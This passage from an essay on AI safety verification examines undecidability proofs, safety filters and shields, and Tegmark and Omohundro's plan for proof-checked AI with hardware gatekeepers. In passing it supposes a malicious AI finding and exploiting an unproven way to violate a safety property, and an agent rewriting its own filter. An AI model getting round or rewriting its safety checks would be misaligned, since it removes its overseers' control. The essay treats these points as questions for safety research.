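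Their argument doesn't rule out safety filters because it relies on a stricter definition of control. They call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it from acting when it would harm people "and allows it otherwise". The controller must therefore never block a harmless action, a requirement that a safety filter doesn't have to meet.

When the program in their proof runs T, a filter can let T run for any length of time and block the harmful action if the program ever reaches it. The filter doesn't need to know whether T will stop, but it does need to recognise the harmful action. That brings back the problems of dynamics and failure sets, which are different from undecidability. If the danger lies several steps ahead, the filter can search a finite model, as the car's shield did, and refuse any action that it can't show to be safe.

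The theorem implies that a checker that reads whole programs, always gives an answer and never approves a harmful program must reject infinitely many harmless ones. If it rejected only a finite number, someone could list them as exceptions and so obtain a perfect checker, which can't exist. But it doesn't follow that the rejected programs include any that people want to run.

Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification because it works only for restricted programs and inputs. They think a superintelligence would need to be unrestricted to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't establish which systems would be useful.

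Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose building systems from a finite set of operations that engineers have already proved to be aligned, and requiring every system to stop after finitely many steps. Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite system is different from certifying a property for all finite systems at once, which no algorithm can do in general. A company with one filter and one finite model needs to check only that pair, although even this may take too long.

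Gumbau Mezquita also extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. In general, no algorithm can determine from the present version's safety whether the next version will be safe. Using a second general AI as a supervisor doesn't help, because someone then has to verify the supervisor.

These results are about predicting the agent's behaviour. Some of the certificates for language-model agents hold for any controller, so they would still hold if the agent rewrote itself every night. The problem returns if the agent can rewrite its filter. The company could then accept only updates that come with a valid proof, though it would also reject some good ones.

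Gumbau Mezquita, unlike the other critics, discusses shields by name and treats them as a real way around the theorems. But a shield prevents the agent from taking any action that the shield's restricted language can't express. Requiring the agent to prove each action safe also rules out some safe actions, because their proofs are too complicated to check. The paper concludes that there is a tradeoff between generality and certified safety. This is a serious problem for an open-ended agent, but it doesn't mean that every filter will fail.

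So undecidability alone isn't a reason to avoid building such agents, because it applies equally to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues remark that nobody can prove opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

That doubt could support a decision not to build one if there is also evidence that the harm would be irreversible and that the available safeguards leave too much risk. A company can reason the same way about a single job. If no filter makes an agent safe enough to negotiate with suppliers, the company should give that job to a person.

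### Build only what can be proved safe

Tegmark and Omohundro also believe that unproven systems are too dangerous, but conclude that people should develop better proofs. In their plan, AI may write programs and proofs but never the program that checks the proofs. Powerful hardware would not run code without a valid proof. This would also stop people from running a model without a filter, provided that all sufficiently powerful hardware followed the rule.

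They call this the only path to controllable AI. Their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement can be proved from a set of assumptions if it is true in every situation those assumptions allow. They reason that, because computers have finitely many states, there must be a way to violate any safety property that has no proof. A sufficiently powerful AI system may find that way, and will use it if the system is malicious.

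The argument is sound for a computer that the assumptions describe completely. For anything larger, the lack of a proof shows only that the assumptions allow a failure. For example, if an engineer assumes that a car's brakes can slow it by anything from 0 to 5 m/s², there is no proof that the moving car can stop before it hits a wall. If the brakes in fact always deliver 5 m/s², the car may be safe, and no AI system can exploit a weakness that exists only in the engineer's assumptions. A worse problem is that a system with a valid proof can still fail in a way that the assumptions left out.

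Only a proof can provide a mathematical guarantee, almost by definition, but that doesn't settle whether society should forbid everything else. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their rule to drug regulation, which requires companies to prove a medicine is safe before selling it. Companies do this with clinical trials, which are statistical tests on samples of patients. The comparison therefore supports requiring strong evidence before deployment, but doesn't show that the evidence must be a mathematical proof.

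Tegmark and Omohundro also answer the objection that verified software can't compete. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they learn so well, and that ordinary code could run just as efficiently once the learning is over. They describe two ways to get such code. In the first, an AI system writes out its own knowledge as code, but they worry that this may require human-level AI, which some researchers think would be too late. In the second, separate AI tools extract what the trained network has learned and turn it into code that engineers can verify.

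In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro relies on a gatekeeper instead. The neural network may run any computation, but it must submit each solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper then acts as a safety filter that allows only actions that can be proved safe.

That rule is easy to apply to a bank transfer, but for an email the proof would need a model of how the reader might react. When one commenter asked how anyone could produce a sound model of human psychology, another suggested assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits, but admitted that nobody knows the right number. A yes-or-no answer takes one bit, while a 100-word email contains several hundred even by a low estimate. Until someone justifies a limit that high, an office agent under this rule could answer yes or no but could not email a supplier.
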